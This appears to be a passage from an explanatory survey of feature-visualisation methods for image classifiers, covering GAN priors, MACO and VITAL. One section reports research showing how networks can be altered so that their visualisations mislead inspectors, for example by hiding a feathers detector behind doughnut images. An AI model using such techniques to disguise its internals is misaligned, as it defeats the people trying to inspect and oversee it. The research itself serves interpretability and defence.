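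Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured such gaps in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*. They used a segmentation network to label the objects in real and generated scenes, and compared how much of the picture each kind of object occupied. GANs trained on photographs of churches produced too few people and vehicles, among other things. The researchers also searched for the image a GAN could make that was closest to a given photograph. Where the photograph contained people, the GAN often produced a plausible scene that left them out, rather than one with distorted figures.

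It is hard to notice when a GAN omits a kind of object. If a classifier recognised churches partly by the crowds outside, a sampler using a GAN that omits people might return convincing images of churches without crowds. The omitted objects are also likely to be incidental ones, which are the source of spurious features.

The images also depend on the classifier's architecture. DGN-AM worked best on CaffeNet, a close relative of the network whose features its generator inverts. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet, although both are more accurate classifiers. The generator's codes may suit the newer networks less well, or those networks' gradients may be harder to follow. Either way, a poor image from a newer network is weak evidence that the network has learned the class poorly.

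### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues used two methods to build networks in which a unit's visualisation had nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. They tested both methods on visualisations made with hand-designed priors.

In one study, researchers added a small detector to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) that tells photographs from the images that arise during a visualisation search. They also altered a unit so that, for example, it copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts otherwise. The altered unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. The same method could shuffle the visualisations of the whole last layer or replace one with the *Mona Lisa*. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, and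 the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no detector. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added a computation that outputs zero when the activation is within the range seen for photographs and dominates when it is higher. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy did not change.

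Geirhos and colleagues did not test whether a GAN or a diffusion model would defeat these alterations. In their closest tests, starting the search from a photograph instead of noise did not help against the second method. Turning off the usual random shifts, scaling and rotation made the visualisations look quite different, but the detector recognised them just as well.

A learned prior is stricter than either change and could work. If the detector classified the generated images as photographs, the altered unit would respond to feathers and the samples would show feathers. A sampler that kept activations within the range of photographs would also avoid the second trap. But someone who expected a diffusion model to be used could train the detector on its output. Early estimates of the clean image are also blurred, so even the original detector might classify them as synthetic, and the gradient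 would then push the image towards doughnuts while its layout forms.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2024) show that retraining alone can also falsify a unit's visualisations. However, the photographs that activate the unit most strongly stay largely the same and can expose the change.

### A gap in ordinary networks

Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They tested whether a visualisation of a class activates the same units in each layer as photographs of that class. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. Photographs of objects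 outside ImageNet's classes were still much more similar to one another, so unfamiliar content doesn't explain the low scores.

Images from a learned prior would probably score higher, since they look more like photographs. But a high score can be misleading, as an example from Geirhos and colleagues shows. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualisation of realistic cows on grass would score well without revealing that the cow is irrelevant to the unit. A natural-image prior makes such images more likely.

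They also prove that an image with the highest activation and one with the lowest say little about the rest of a unit's behaviour unless one already knows a lot about the unit. One of their constructions can be reduced to an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

$$f(x)=x_1,\qquad f'(x)=1-x_2$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$ and their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$, so a search for these extremes could return the same two images for both. But for the image $(1,1)$, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. If $x_1$ stands for a cow and $1-x_2$ for grass, maximizing either unit can produce an image of a cow on grass, although the first unit responds only to the cow and the second only to the grass.

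The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like this. It also covers only methods that look for extreme activations. A sampler that returned images at many levels of activation would provide more information, but only if its prior allowed cows and grass to appear separately.

### The case for natural images

The main defence of using the prior is that classifiers are used on natural images. If a pattern never occurs in photographs, we learn little from its effect on the score about how the classifier will handle photographs. This is a good reason to ignore metamers and many fooling images, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. The argument applies poorly to the features that Ilyas and colleagues found, because those help to classify real photographs.

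Zhou and colleagues also defend natural images as a reference because people can inspect them directly, and because a vision model trained on photographs already represents such images, so showing its features there loses little. They don't equate realism with interpretability, and they suggest a different reference when people can't interpret the raw data. For seismic waveforms, for example, they would use reconstructed maps of how fast waves travel underground.

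A natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that affect the classifier's output. The choice of prior therefore depends on the question. A strong prior is more acceptable for studying what a classifier responds to in holiday photographs than for finding ways to fool it.

### MACO fixes the frequencies

A weaker prior lets more of the classifier's own preferences through. MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues, fixes only the strengths of the waves that make up an image and searches over their phases $\varphi$, which determine where the peaks fall. The reason for this choice is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. With $\mathcal F$ for the Fourier transform and $r$ for the average strengths, the search is

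$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_\varphi\;\mathbb E_\tau\left[S_c\left(\tau\left(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right],\qquad r=\mathbb E_x\,|\mathcal F(x)|$$

Here $\tau$ is a random crop, covering a quarter of the image on average, with a little added noise. The search runs for 256 steps. Older methods discouraged fine detail but still allowed it, and for a vision transformer they produced images with far more high-frequency energy than photographs have, an excess that MACO prevents by construction.

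Fel and colleagues used each of three networks to make images for 500 ImageNet classes, then ran the images through six other classifiers. The older method in the table comes from *Feature Visualization*.

| Network under study | Recognised by the other classifiers, MACO | Same, older method |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

MACO's images therefore contain features that several classifiers associate with the class. They are still far from photographs. Their FID is between 231 and 313, only slightly better than the older method's 250 to 318.

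In an experiment on FlexiViT, the network gave higher scores to images that looked less natural. Removing the crops and noise raised the class logit from about 5 to 11.7 but worsened the FID from 208 to 325.

Unlike a generator, MACO's prior can't add a fence behind a llama, but its pictures are harder to read, as the comparison with EnergyDPS showed. Even this weak prior can hide a spurious feature, because, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge, showing one may require an image whose frequencies are unlike those of natural images. For example, a wire mesh that fills the frame concentrates its energy in a few waves, and MACO can't produce such an image because it fixes the strength of every wave.

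### VITAL matches the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, does not maximise the class score. It matches the activations of 50 reference photographs, one channel at a time. For each channel, meaning the responses of one filter across the image, it proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the channel's activations in each reference photograph from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists.
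2. Rank the activations of the generated image in the same way.
3. Give each position in the generated image a target, namely the reference value with the same rank.
4. Change the pixels to reduce the squared difference between the activations and their targets.

Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions, and the averaged reference list is 0, 1, 2, 4. The targets are 2, 0, 4 and 1, and the mean squared difference is 0.5. VITAL sums these differences over several layers and adds small penalties for noise. The matching discourages a picture full of repeated eyes, because the photographs contain only a few strong "eye" activations.

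Görgün and colleagues tested the images on the network under study and on CLIP, which had to choose the right class from 1,000 names.

| Network under study | Recognised by that network, MACO | Same, VITAL | Recognised by CLIP, MACO | Same, VITAL | Same, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29% | 100% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9% | 100% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 100% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
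| ViT-L-16 | 44% | 100% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 25% | 90% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

VITAL's figures are close to those for real photographs for most of the networks. MACO's low figures are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' results, in which even classifiers other than the target recognised most of MACO's images. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

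VITAL's matching ignores where in the image each activation occurs. Görgün and colleagues report that the method renders complex arrangements poorly, such as an ambulance's, and loses local detail, which gave a Persian cat an unrealistic structure.

VITAL needs no generator, so it avoids the problem of objects that a generator leaves out, but its reference photographs raise a similar problem. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, CLIP recognised only 47% of the images made for ResNet-50, down from 67%, while ResNet-50 itself still recognised nearly all of them. The references can change what people see in an image without changing the classifier's prediction. If most of the reference llamas stand behind fences and the network responds to fences at all, VITAL will tend to draw a fence, whether or not it affects the llama score.

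To reduce this problem for hidden units, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. For a unit that responds to ears, this can remove the grass from the image. The main results for class outputs don't use the weighting. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed the cap but not the stem. They describe this as a trade-off because people find a whole mushroom easier to understand, but the cap alone is closer to what the network uses.

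VITAL can also separate the different things that activate one unit by first grouping the reference photographs. For one ResNet-50 unit, MACO produced a single confusing image, while VITAL produced one image of a burrito and another of a dog's body. But VITAL can only show what the references contain. If a network labels any picture with a fork in it "cicada", VITAL will not show the fork when its references are ordinary photographs of cicadas.
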